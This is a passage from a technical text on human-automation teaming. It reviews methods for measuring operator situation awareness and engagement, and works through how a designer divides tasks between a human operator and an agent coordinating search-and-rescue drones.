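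1. List the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. Write the questions from this list.
2. Give participants three to five practice trials.
3. Run the scenario and freeze it at random moments, at least two or three times. Wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, and leave three to six minutes between freezes.
4. Hide the displays and ask 10 to 15 questions, taking no more than two minutes.
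5. Resume the task.
6. Compare the answers with the true state of the system at the freeze, and score perception, comprehension and projection separately.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) wrote 91 questions of this kind for a flight simulation in which people manage fuel, radios, warning lights and an autopilot. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) The table paraphrases three of them and adds a counterpart for the reactor operator.

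| Level | In the flight simulation | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is pump 3 on? | How far open is the cooling valve? |
| Comprehension | Is the fuel in tank A rising? | Is the valve further open than it should be at this point in the batch? |
| Projection | If nobody touches the pumps, will tank A be below its lower limit in 30 seconds? | Will the valve reach its limit in the next ten minutes? |

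To answer the comprehension question about the tank, a participant has to know which pumps feed or drain it, which of those are running and how their flows add up. Other questions are about the autopilot, such as whether it is running on its backup computer or about to fail. Any test of a human-autonomy team needs questions like these, because the agent is part of the situation.

The answers are objective, but choosing the questions takes judgement. Smith and colleagues count a question about whether a radio session will begin in the next 30 seconds as comprehension, though it is about the future. The form of the questions also affects the scores. They used only yes-or-no questions, six per level at each freeze, so a participant who knew nothing would get about three right by guessing. The average was 4.87, or 81%, but if participants guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 62%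 of the answers.

SAGAT has better evidence behind it than any rival measure. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) counted how often it detected a difference that researchers had reason to expect, such as one between two displays. It did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the procedure properly. The true rate is probably lower, because Endsley was evaluating her own invention and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. However, many other researchers ran the underlying studies.

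Critics object that the questions may change what people know by reminding them of things or teaching them what to watch. Endsley found no adverse effect on performance or workload in the 11 studies that measured this. This suggests that the questions aren't disruptive, but participants could perform equally well while paying more attention to whatever the last questions were about. Drawing the questions at random from a large set makes it harder for participants to shift their attention in this way.

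A more serious limitation for studying automation is that SAGAT's questions interrupt the boredom that causes much of the loss of awareness. An operator who answers questions every five minutes never experiences an uneventful hour. To measure what an operator understands after such an hour, an experimenter has to let it pass before freezing the simulation, which yields very few answers per person.

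### Asking while the task continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions while the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the experimenter records the answer and how long it took. An operator who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond quickly. In a control room, a colleague could ask the same questions in ordinary conversation.

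SPAM is less sensitive than SAGAT and detected the expected difference in 64% of the studies that Endsley reviewed. Response times also depend on how busy the operator is, and since operators can delay answering until they are less busy, the method tends to miss the moments when awareness is most at risk. SPAM can also disrupt the work, and it worsened performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies. A question about the cooling valve can prompt the operator to look at it, which changes the awareness being measured.

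### Ratings by the operator or an observer

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) takes a few minutes and works for almost any job. After the task, people rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The usual score is

SART = understanding – (demand – supply)

Suppose two operators both rate their understanding 5 and their supply of attention 4 on a seven-point scale. One had a busy shift and rates demand 6, which gives a SART score of 5 – (6 – 4) = 3. The other had a quiet shift and rates demand 2, which gives 5 – (2 – 4) = 7, more than twice the score for the same reported understanding. A designer who automates most of a task could therefore raise its SART score just by making the work easier.

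Self-ratings also reflect people's confidence and, because people give them after the task, how well the task went. Both influences help explain why the ratings agree so poorly with objective tests. Confidence is itself worth measuring, because an operator who wrongly feels well informed sees no reason to check. In one method, QUASA, people therefore judge whether a statement about the situation is true and then rate how sure they are.

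An expert observer can rate what the operator does, such as cross-checking instruments or telling a colleague about a change. Observers can work from recordings, so this is one of the few methods available after an accident. But they have to infer the operator's understanding from behaviour. In several rating schemes for medical teams, observers agreed less about awareness than about other skills.

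### Planting an event

Experimenters can also plant a fault and see whether the operator catches it, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did with failing gauges. This comes closest to what a designer needs to know because it directly measures how long the operator takes to notice the fault.

A planted fault tests awareness of only one thing. For example, a driver who spots a pedestrian may not know which route the car is following. A lack of response is also ambiguous, because the operator may have missed the fault, misread it, or understood it and judged it harmless. Planting more faults gives more data, but people soon start to expect them.

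For the same reasons, good performance does not show that an operator has good awareness. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) found in a meta-analysis that measures of awareness predicted performance weakly on average, and that the strength of the relationship varied widely. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. Whether the association is weak or moderate, a skilled operator can perform well with poor awareness as long as nothing unusual happens.

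### Thought probes and response times

The most direct way to measure engagement is to interrupt people and ask what they were just thinking about. Casner and Schooler did this with pilots on approach in a simulator. These thought probes can detect mind wandering that has no outward sign, as long as people notice that their minds have wandered and answer honestly.

Probes give only a rough estimate for any one person. If an operator reports unrelated thoughts at 4 of 12 probes in an hour, the best estimate is that they have such thoughts 33% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%. Probing more often narrows the interval but also draws the operator's attention back to the task more often. Probes work better for comparing groups, such as operators using two versions of an agent. Researchers should also ask which part of the task the person was thinking about.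 The Eastern crew could have truthfully said they were thinking about the aircraft, even though they hadn't noticed it was descending.

A secondary task measures attention indirectly. The operator does the main job and also presses a button whenever a light comes on. Slower presses suggest that the main job is taking more attention. This inference is unreliable for monitoring jobs, since a slow press might come from an operator who is absorbed in the displays or from one who is daydreaming. The light also gives a bored operator something to do.

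One way around this is to time responses that are already part of the job. In *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, 60 participants corrected drifting scales throughout a flight simulation while the experimenters added other tasks to raise the demand on attention. A statistical model used response times, brain activity and self-ratings to estimate how many corrections each participant missed. Its estimates correlated at about .96 with the actual number, and the average response time and its variability contributed most. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because response times and misses came from the same task. Still, the method is easy to adopt, since many agents already prompt people to confirm or acknowledge things, and logging how long they take gives them no extra work.

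### What eye movements show

Eye trackers record fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. The trackers show where a person looks without interrupting their work, but not how the person interprets what they see.

They may also help to distinguish disengagement from falling vigilance, two causes of poor monitoring. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to supervise a simple autopilot for about 90 minutes. The speed, altitude, heading and flaps wavered constantly. Occasionally, one of these values changed markedly for three seconds, and the participant had to judge whether the change followed a rule.

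Ficarella and colleagues varied engagement by making participants wait between 8 and 92 seconds for the next change. Short waits were the most common, so that a long wait would not signal that a change was due. They varied vigilance through time spent on the task. They analysed eye data only from the four seconds before each change, when nothing on the screen should have drawn participants' gaze.

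After longer waits, participants made fewer saccades and fewer but longer fixations. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their fixations became shorter. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, but this varied so much between people that the result was uncertain. In the fitted models, saccades were about 10% less frequent after the longest wait than after the shortest, and responses were roughly a quarter of a second slower. Blinks became about 60% more frequent between the start and end of the session.

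The evidence for disengagement is the stronger of the two because the slower responses support it. Responses did not slow down over the session, however, and accuracy held steady, so the blinking may reflect tired eyes rather than a loss of vigilance that matters for the job. No one asked the participants what they were thinking about, so the experiment does not establish that their minds wandered during long waits.

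Ficarella and colleagues also tried to predict from eye movements whether the next response would be fast or slow. Their best accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained and tested a separate model for each participant, so even this small advantage applies only to a person whose data the model was trained on, doing the same task.

### The EEG engagement index

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal mixes rhythms of different speeds, and a computer can work out how much power, or strength, it has in each band of frequencies. The best-known engagement index uses three bands. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, set theta at 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha at 8 to 13 and beta at 13 to 22. Theta and alpha tend to be stronger when people are less alert, and beta when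 they are mentally active, so the index divides one by the other two:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, chose this formula from four candidates, which they tested along with three control formulas. Each formula switched a task between manual and automatic. Under negative feedback, the task became manual when the index fell and automatic when it rose. If the index follows engagement, manual work should raise it and watching the automation should lower it, so the task should alternate steadily between the two modes. Under positive feedback the rule was reversed, and such an index should keep the task in one mode for long stretches. An index unrelated to engagement should behave much the same under both rules. Beta / (alpha + theta) came closest to the expected behaviour.

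Freeman, who noted that Pope and colleagues had only six participants, repeated the test with 36 people and three formulas. Only beta / (alpha + theta) consistently produced more switching under negative feedback. This is good evidence that the index responds to the change between doing a task and watching it, but weaker evidence that it measures attention, because people who take over a tracking task also start moving a joystick.

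Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used a version suited to continuous monitoring. They recorded from four sites on the top and back of the head and multiplied the ratio by 20, which usually gives values between 2 and 20. With invented band powers of 45% theta, 35% alpha and 20% beta,

20 × 20 / (35 + 45) = 5

They calculated the index from the most recent 20 seconds of signal and updated it every 2 seconds. This sliding window smooths out brief fluctuations but makes the index slow to reflect changes. Ten seconds after an operator's attention lapses, half the signal in the window still comes from before the lapse. This delay hardly matters for a reactor operator with four minutes to respond, but it would matter for a driver.

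An index value of 5 has no fixed meaning because laboratories define the frequency bands differently (Smith and colleagues extend beta to 30 cycles per second) and people differ, so researchers normally compare a person with their own baseline. The index also doesn't show what a person is engaged with. In *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks*, the index mainly reflected the overall effort of keeping up, while the simpler ratio of beta to alpha followed changes in demand more closely. But other researchers have used that ratio to measure stress, cognitive decline and how much people like advertising banners, which suggests that it isn't specific to attention either.

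### Predicting awareness from body signals

If body signals revealed awareness as well as engagement, researchers could measure both without stopping the task. Smith and colleagues tested this on 31 people, who worked in the flight simulation for 24 minutes. The simulation froze twelve times so that they could answer questions. Six sensors recorded brain activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The researchers then looked for combinations of signals that predicted the answers at each freeze.

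They reported accuracy as Q², the share of the variation in new scores that a model predicts. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. They tried putting all the signals into one model, and also building a separate model for each sensor, then weighting and combining the predictions.

| What the model predicted | One model, six sensors | Combined models, six sensors | Combined models, EEG and eyes only |
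|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total score | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

When Smith and colleagues shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, Q² fell below zero, so the signals carry some information. The predictions were still rough: for the total score, the combined six-sensor models had an average error of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for shuffled data. The comprehension result looks fragile, since it went from nothing to 0.29 when they combined the same signals differently. Smith and colleagues say that the predictions may not yet be useful for real-time intervention.

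These figures do not show that the models would work on new people. Smith and colleagues left out one person at a time when checking candidate models, but for the reported accuracy, every participant contributed to both the training and the test data. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising a person's typical signals and predicting that person's typical score. Shuffling does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between people and their scores. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, about six minutes of work, so training and test scores often shared some of the same answers. Both problems probably make the accuracy higher than it would be for new people. All the data came from one simulation, so it is also unknown whether the models would work on another task.

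The field as a whole has the same weakness. Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, report that most datasets have fewer than 30 participants and come from controlled laboratory tasks. They also warn that, in live use, a false alarm could make an agent interrupt an attentive operator or take over their work, and a miss could leave an inattentive operator without help. They recommend treating the estimate of awareness as one input to a decision, attaching a measure of uncertainty to it, and making any response gradual and reversible.

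### Choosing a measure

A design study can combine methods, such as SAGAT for awareness and thought probes for engagement, in separate runs so that the questions do not interfere with each other. Live monitoring has to rely on signals that the work already produces or that sensors can collect unobtrusively. After an accident, investigators can often establish what the displays showed and what the crew did and said, but they must infer what the crew understood, and knowing the outcome biases that inference.

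| Measure | Design study | Live monitoring | Accident review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | First choice for awareness in a simulator | Unsuitable, since the work cannot stop | Only by replaying the scenario with other crews |
| Questions during the task (SPAM) | Where freezing is impractical | Sparingly, in quiet periods | Unsuitable |
| Self-ratings (SART) | For confidence, alongside an objective test | After a shift, as feedback | Weak, because people know the outcome |
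| Observer ratings | For checking habits and teamwork | During supervised work | Useful with recordings, ideally by raters who do not know the outcome |
| Planted events | For time to notice | Only where a missed event is harmless | Unsuitable, though the real failure gives similar data |
| Thought probes | For comparing groups | Too disruptive for regular use | Unsuitable |
| Response times | For changes in attention | Practical where the job already requires responses | Useful if the system kept logs |
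| Eye movements | For where and how people look | Promising for missed checks and drowsiness | Useful if a camera was running |
| EEG index | For comparing conditions within a person | Experimental | Rarely available |
| Combined body signals | For research on prediction | Unproven on new people and tasks | Rarely available |

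## Deciding which parts of each task the human keeps

Designers have to divide the work between the human and the automation, which engineers call function allocation, before they can measure how engaged the operator is. A workable procedure has five steps: list the tasks, split each one into the four stages of automation, mark the failures that a human must catch, allocate each stage, and check what kind of job remains for the person.

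In this fictional example, a mountain rescue service wants one operator to search for a missing walker with four uncrewed aircraft. Today, one person flies a single aircraft by hand while a colleague watches the camera feed. In the new design, an agent will coordinate all four aircraft, and the designer has to decide what the operator will still do.

### Leftovers and lists

Automating whatever the agent can do, the most tempting approach, leaves the operator with duties that nobody would have put together on purpose. The agent would fly the aircraft, keep them apart, photograph the ground and pick out anything shaped like a person. The operator would judge the blurred photographs that the agent couldn't classify, telephone the ground team, and take over any aircraft that its agent could no longer fly. Bainbridge called the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and noted that designers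 may give little thought to supporting them.

Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the difficult parts harder, as Bainbridge observed. An operator who has just flown over a valley by hand knows that its north side was in shadow, so a dark patch there could be a jacket or a rock. Someone who sees only the photograph has to judge the patch without knowing about the shadow. People may also resist such a job. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

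A more principled approach is to compare what people and machines do well. The best-known comparison is a list of 11 statements in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces a version in which people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and forceful control, routine work, storing information briefly, deduction and doing many things at once. A designer who applied the list literally would automate every function that machines perform better and leave the rest to people.

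That division depends on what machines can do. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that beat people at recognising faces in some circumstances, and computers that learned from examples, which no machine could do in 1951. Software that spots people in aerial photographs would take another function away from the search operator. As machines improve, a designer who follows the list still ends up giving the operator whatever functions are left over. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that anyone who understood how people perform a function should be able to build a machine that does it as well or better, and he called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

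The rest of the 1951 report has aged better than its list and gives designers more useful advice. Fitts and his co-authors urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. They warned that pilots who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose their skill at landing by hand. They pointed out that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand. They therefore wanted people to have active roles, because activity keeps people alert.

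Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject allocation by comparison. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a machine does not simply replace the person who used to do a task. For example, once the agent flies the four aircraft, the search operator has to keep track of where they are, work out why one has turned back and decide how far to trust the agent's photographs. None of this work existed when a pilot flew a single aircraft by hand. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how people and machines can work well together instead of who does what.

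Critics of function allocation are right about the effects of automation, but someone still has to decide, for example, whether the agent or the operator picks the next valley to search. De Winter and Dodou cite a reply by Lintern, who argued that nobody who drops a concrete interest in allocation can expect to work with engineers. De Winter and Dodou also complain that theories of human-machine cooperation offer no explicit guidance on whether to automate a function.

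They defend the list, however, as a scientific theory meant to explain allocations that engineers have already made, not to guide new ones. Designers most need that guidance, and knowing what people usually automate doesn't show what they should automate. The list can still rule out allocations that the person or the machine could not carry out, but it is a poor way to choose among the others.

### Listing the tasks and their failures

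SafeTeam, a European research project on digital assistants in aviation, set out in *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) a method for dividing tasks between people and automation. The method is for designers with little or no training in human factors. They describe the current work in the first phase, design the new division of work in the second and assess its risks in the third.

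The description is a hierarchical task analysis, a tree with the overall goal at the top. Each task branches into at least two subtasks, and the branches end in simple operations after four or five levels at most. Designers colour each operation by who performs it and note the order in which operations happen. They then tag each operation with one of the four stages of automation. An operation that seems to need two tags may need to be split.

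In the search, "look for the walker" splits into photographing the ground, picking out shapes that could be a person, deciding whether to look again, and sending an aircraft back. A designer who doesn't split it might see a single task that the agent can do and automate all of it, including deciding whether to look again.

SafeTeam has designers use interviews and observation to draw this tree for the existing system before they draw one for the new system. This can reveal work that no job description mentions. For example, the colleague who watches the camera today may also remind the pilot about the battery, and the new design has to assign that job to a person or a machine. SafeTeam criticises the older procedure by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens because it has designers choose what to automate and evaluate the effects on people afterwards, when they may already have spent a lot of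 time and money.

The next step is to mark the failures that a human must catch. SafeTeam lets designers flag known risks in the first phase but leaves most questions about risk to the third. It is better to ask them before allocating any work, because the time available to catch a failure limits who can catch it.

For example, two aircraft 150 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 15 metres per second, will collide in five seconds. An operator who is studying a photograph from a third aircraft can't notice, understand and act in that time. The agent has to prevent the collision, or the designer has to keep the aircraft at different altitudes.

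An error about where to search develops much more slowly. If the walker's family named the wrong car park, the agent may search the wrong valley for an hour, and an operator who talked to the family has plenty of time to notice the mistake.

It is harder to catch the image software overlooking a walker. The operator has time to correct the mistake, but nothing draws attention to it, because the photograph is one of perhaps 1,200 an hour in which the software marked nothing. If the operator checks a random 60 of them, the chance of seeing the one that shows the walker is 5%. Such a check can reveal that the software is performing badly, but it isn't a dependable way to find the walker. Sending a second aircraft over the same ground from another angle would probably work better.

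### Who should choose the action

The choice of action is usually the hardest stage to allocate. One policy is to automate the gathering and analysis of information and leave the choice to the human. In the search, the agent would map where the walker is likely to be and mark possible sightings, and the operator would decide where to go next and which sightings to examine more closely. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues supports this policy, though the evidence comes from few experiments. Similarly, the National Academies expect AI systems to be most useful, and least likely to put people out of the loop, when they help people understand events, particularly by combining large and varied data sets.

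Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested a version of this policy on 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to follow a flight path, correct instruments that strayed from normal and fire at targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer did all the targeting. In another, it found and identified each target, but the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots responded to straying instruments in 3.28 seconds on average when they controlled the release, compared with 3.81 seconds when the computer did all the targeting. But they followed the flight path, which they treated as the most important task, more accurately when the computer did all the targeting.

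Hancock takes the results as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot, but they are mixed. Neither form of automation made responses to the instruments reliably faster or slower than fully manual work did. The automated trials lasted only six minutes, which is too short for much boredom to set in. Hancock also gives a better reason to leave the pilot in control, which is that society may hold the pilot responsible for the result.

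The policy has two weaknesses. The operator can choose only among the possibilities the agent shows, and four aircraft may need decisions faster than one person can make them. When the computer made the choices in Endsley and Kaber's box experiment, awareness rose and workload fell, although performance improved only slightly, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Handing minor choices to the agent may therefore help an overloaded operator keep track of the search.

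A second policy is to share the choice. Endsley and Kaber's participants performed significantly worse when they worked out options jointly with the computer than when either the person or the computer did so alone. A person sharing the choice has to think of options, read the computer's and compare the two sets. If the agent proposed three valleys and invited the operator to add others, the operator would have to plan the search and check the agent's plan as well. The experiment used a fast task, so it is weak evidence about a slow one like planning a search, where a second opinion might well be worth an extra minute.

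Another way to share the choice is for the agent to recommend an action and the operator to approve it. Bainbridge warned that people who follow advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the actions for themselves. They also get no practice at thinking the problem through. She added that if the operator only passes on the computer's instructions, the computer could just as well send them to a more reliable device. By this argument, a box that asks the operator to approve every turn of every aircraft is worthless. The National Academies think advice may help if people can easily understand its basis. The operator could usefully review a plan that shows why the agent recommends a valley, especially if the operator has information that the agent lacks, such as the walker's fear of heights.

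A third policy is to automate the entire task and plan for a disengaged human. The National Academies accept that this may be necessary when a person has too little time to act, as in cybersecurity. They also report that intermediate levels of automation improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. This weakens the case for keeping someone partly involved just as a safeguard, because that person may not be ready to catch failures.

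If a designer plans for the operator to be disengaged, an aircraft that loses its way has to hover, return or land without help. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously because a gradual decline is harder to detect, so an aircraft whose camera is fogging up should report the fault instead of sending steadily worse photographs. If the operator will eventually have to take over, the design also has to help them understand the situation quickly. A designer who can't meet these requirements should not rely on full automation.

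### The allocation for the search

The designer can use different policies for different parts of the search. The table below leaves the choice of action to the operator where there is time for it and where the operator may know things that the agent does not.

| Task | Gather information | Analyse it | Choose an action | Carry it out | Failure the operator must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the search | Agent collects maps and weather; operator questions the family | Agent maps where the walker is likely to be; operator corrects the map | Operator picks the areas and their order | Agent sends out the routes | A search in the wrong place |
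| Look for the walker | Agent photographs the ground, with a second aircraft covering each area later | Agent marks possible sightings | Operator dismisses each sighting, orders a closer look or alerts the ground team | Agent flies the closer look; operator calls the team | A marked shape that is not a person |
| Keep the aircraft apart | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | None, because there is no time |
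| Manage the batteries | Agent | Agent | Agent recalls an aircraft at a fixed reserve | Agent | Ground left unsearched after a recall |

Having the operator plan the search and the agent fly it is a hypothesis to test, since there is little evidence from uncrewed aircraft. In the experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, one of the military studies that Jamieson and Skraaning list, people planned routes for such aircraft and did worse with more automation. This allocation may work better, but nothing in the table guarantees it.

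The last step is to look at the operator's job as a whole. Suppose the agent marks 40 possible sightings an hour and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, for a total of 20 minutes. Two changes of plan take another 10 minutes, and checking 60 unmarked photographs at 10 seconds each takes 10 more. That adds up to 40 minutes, which leaves some time for phone calls and surprises. If an engineer then makes the image software more sensitive and it marks 80 sightings an hour, the total rises to 60 minutes. The operator could no longer do the job, even though the table would stay the same, because no time would be left for calls or surprises. Over bare moorland, the software might mark only two sightings an hour, and the operator would have about 21 minutes of work and a lot of time in which their attention could drift.

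Counting minutes does not show whether the work makes sense to the person doing it. SafeTeam suggests asking whether the remaining tasks are varied or monotonous, and whether the design has removed work that used to support a later decision. In the old system, the pilot learned which slopes were in shadow by flying the aircraft. The new operator has to judge sightings without having flown, so the designer might add a map of the ground that the cameras showed poorly.

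In SafeTeam, designers record these side effects in a table, with a row for each operation that the new design adds or affects. One example is an assistant that warns pilots when an approach to landing is likely to become unstable. The assistant adds two operations, collecting data and making the prediction. The example also lists five existing operations it would affect, such as monitoring speed and announcing deviations to the other pilot.

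In the third phase, designers add columns for risks and for ways to reduce them. The main risk for the five existing operations is that the pilot monitoring the approach becomes complacent. The proposed remedies are training and, for most of the operations, well-chosen alert limits or standard terminology. A false prediction could prompt a needless second attempt at landing or make a dangerous approach seem safe, and the remedy for that risk is still "to be decided".

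The method makes designers notice that an assistant changes work they never meant to automate, but the risks it identifies are much harder to remove. In the example, training leaves the monitoring pilot with the same dull job. SafeTeam also acknowledged that the final version of its method was untested, so its goal of achieving 80% of the results for 20% of the cost is unproven. It still recommends consulting human factors experts where possible. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found relatively few guidelines on allocating functions in systems where tasks move back and forth between person and machine, so designers of those systems have little other guidance.

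### When more automation pays

Suppose the designer now considers letting the agent dismiss unlikely sightings by itself. This would save time whenever the agent is right, but when it is wrong, the aircraft would fly away from the walker. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on three quantities:

- p is the failure rate, the share of cases in which the machine fails.
- g is the gain per routine case, or how much better the more automated design does when the machine works.
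- c is the added loss per failure, or how much worse the more automated design does when the machine fails.

The average benefit per case is

(1 – p) × g – p × c

and this is positive when

p < g / (g + c)

If a correct dismissal saves one minute of search time and a wrong one adds 200 minutes, then g = 1 and c = 200. The limit is 1/201, or just under 0.5%. On average, the change would save about 0.6 minutes per sighting at a failure rate of 0.2%, but add about a minute at a rate of 1%.

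This rule is easy to misuse because c is not fixed. It depends on how often the operator catches the machine's failures, and people watch a machine less as it becomes more reliable. *From Here to Autonomy* describes this as part of the automation conundrum.

Suppose a wrong dismissal adds 400 minutes if nobody notices it and nothing if the operator does. If the operator misses half of the wrong dismissals, the average added time, c, is 200 minutes and the limit is about 0.5%, so an agent that is wrong in 0.4% of cases is worth using. The developers then reduce its failure rate to 0.3%. The operator sees fewer errors, checks less often and now misses 90% of them, which raises c to 360 and lowers the limit to 1/361, or about 0.28%. The agent's failure rate is now above the limit, so using it is slightly worse than leaving the dismissals to the operator, even though it has become more reliable.

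Better reliability doesn't always backfire like this. In this example, c cannot exceed 400 even if the operator misses every failure. An agent that is wrong in fewer than 1 in 401 cases, or about 0.25%, is therefore worth using even if nobody watches it. A cautious designer should calculate the limit by assuming that the operator catches nothing, and treat any failures the operator does catch as an extra benefit. Even an agent that made no errors would need to get through about 1,200 realistic test cases before the designer could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 0.25%.

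The rule also treats 200 savings of one minute as equal to one delay of 200 minutes. This is wrong if the walker is freezing, because a long delay could be fatal while occasional one-minute savings may make no difference. The designer should therefore base g and c on the walker's chance of survival instead of minutes.

### The dispute over levels of automation

The procedure above allocates each stage of each task separately. Many designers instead describe a system by its level of automation, a position on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. One of the best-known scales, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it ignores the human. Researchers disagree about whether such scales help designers.

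David Kaber and Mica Endsley defend levels of automation. According to the National Academies' summary, they argue that levels give researchers a systematic way to study how automation affects awareness, workload and performance, and that levels describe decisions every designer of automation has to make. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley has designers choose a level for each function, such as guidance or object recognition, and lets it change over time. The search could have a high level for keeping the aircraft apart and a low one for judging sightings. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber admits that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results. He calls for more detailed models, and for keeping the existing ones until something better is available.

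Critics of levels of automation include Bradshaw and colleagues, Dekker and Woods, and the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In a 2012 report that SafeTeam quotes, the board complained that people had turned descriptions of automation into plans for developing it, as though a vehicle worked at a single level. The board wrote that a mission consists of many functions and that the allocation of each one can change. This is a fair objection to giving a whole system a single label, but it doesn't apply to Endsley's version of the levels.

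Jamieson and Skraaning make the more serious objection that levels do not predict how people will perform in complex work. They quote Price's 1985 judgement that the huge amounts of human performance data needed for reliable predictions did not exist and probably never would. They doubt that more detailed models would help if the underlying concepts are faulty. They also rightly reject the argument for keeping levels until something better comes along, since the lack of an alternative does not make poor predictions more accurate.

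Levels of automation also leave out some important design questions. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan the operation of highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether the crew should deal with many separate agents or with one that represented them all, and they found no useful guidance in the research on levels. The designer of the search must likewise decide whether the operator talks to four aircraft or to a single coordinating agent, and both designs could have the same level of automation.

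SafeTeam takes a middle position, which seems the most sensible. It treats levels as a way to describe a design, not as a target. It also compares a single level for a whole system to a hotel's average review score, which reveals nothing about the menu or the cleanliness of the rooms. Levels are more informative for a single operation, where someone has to specify the agent's authority exactly. For example, a programmer can build "the agent dismisses a sighting unless the operator objects within 30 seconds", which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but would have to guess what the operator may veto if the specification were only "the search runs at level 6".

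## Giving human and agent roles that depend on each other

What the operator and the agent need from each other, and how often, may determine whether the operator is still following events an hour into the mountain search. The allocation of work specifies only who plans, who flies and who judges the photographs.

Suppose the operator picks each area to search and the agent sends the aircraft there. The agent can't send the aircraft on until the operator chooses, and to choose well, the operator has to know which ground the aircraft have covered and how clear the camera images are. The operator therefore checks the agent's work to make the next decision, and usually learns something from it. Someone who only monitors the aircraft nearly always finds that nothing is wrong, so each check gives them less reason to check again.

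In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) cite three types of interdependence from the organisational theorist James Thompson. In pooled interdependence, the parties work separately and their results add up, as when the operator searches one valley and the agent another. In sequential interdependence, one party's output is the other's input, as when the agent's photographs go to the operator. In reciprocal interdependence, outputs go both ways, as when the operator's verdicts on the photographs change the agent's map, which determines where the next photographs come from. Reciprocal work keeps giving the operator new reasons to follow what the agent is doing, whereas pooled work gives none.

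Even then, people will probably attend only to what they need. An operator who judges photographs has good reason to study them but little reason to check whether the aircraft are in the wrong valley. A designer should therefore make the operator's own work depend on the information that would reveal the failures the operator has to catch. The operator also has to need that information often, whereas the reactor operator and the agent depended on each other only at the sixtieth minute.

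An exchange between a human and an agent can also accomplish nothing. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) gives a formal test, illustrated with one agent passing an onion to another. The exchange is constructive if the onion ends up in a state that the goal requires and hasn't gone in a circle. It has gone in a circle if it returns to the giver unchanged, or if the receiver already had it in that state. By analogy, an operator who approves every route without reading it hands the agent back its own plan. A diagram of the system would show the two depending on each other, but the operator would have no more reason to pay attention than someone who only monitors the agent.

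Most of the argument that interdependent roles keep people engaged and aware is still an assumption. People seem to understand work better when they have produced it themselves, which supports giving them work to do but doesn't show that it should depend on a partner's. A direct test would give two groups the same agent and the same amount of work, make only one group's work depend on the agent's, and then pause the task to ask what people knew about the situation. The best-known experiments on role structure each test only part of this.

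### Interdependence analysis, step by step

Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design, a method for working out what people and robots need from each other. They argue that dividing up tasks leaves out the coordination that makes joint work possible. They distinguish two kinds of dependence. A hard dependence is one the task requires, as when a robot can't lift a heavy object alone. A soft dependence is an opportunity to help, such as telling a colleague that it has started to rain. In their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependences, though they give no data for this.

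The central tool is a table, which designers fill in and use as follows:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list what each one requires, including knowledge, skills and resources such as time or battery power.
2. List the possible role arrangements. Each has one performer and at least one supporter.
3. Colour each cell to show how well that party could perform or support the subtask.
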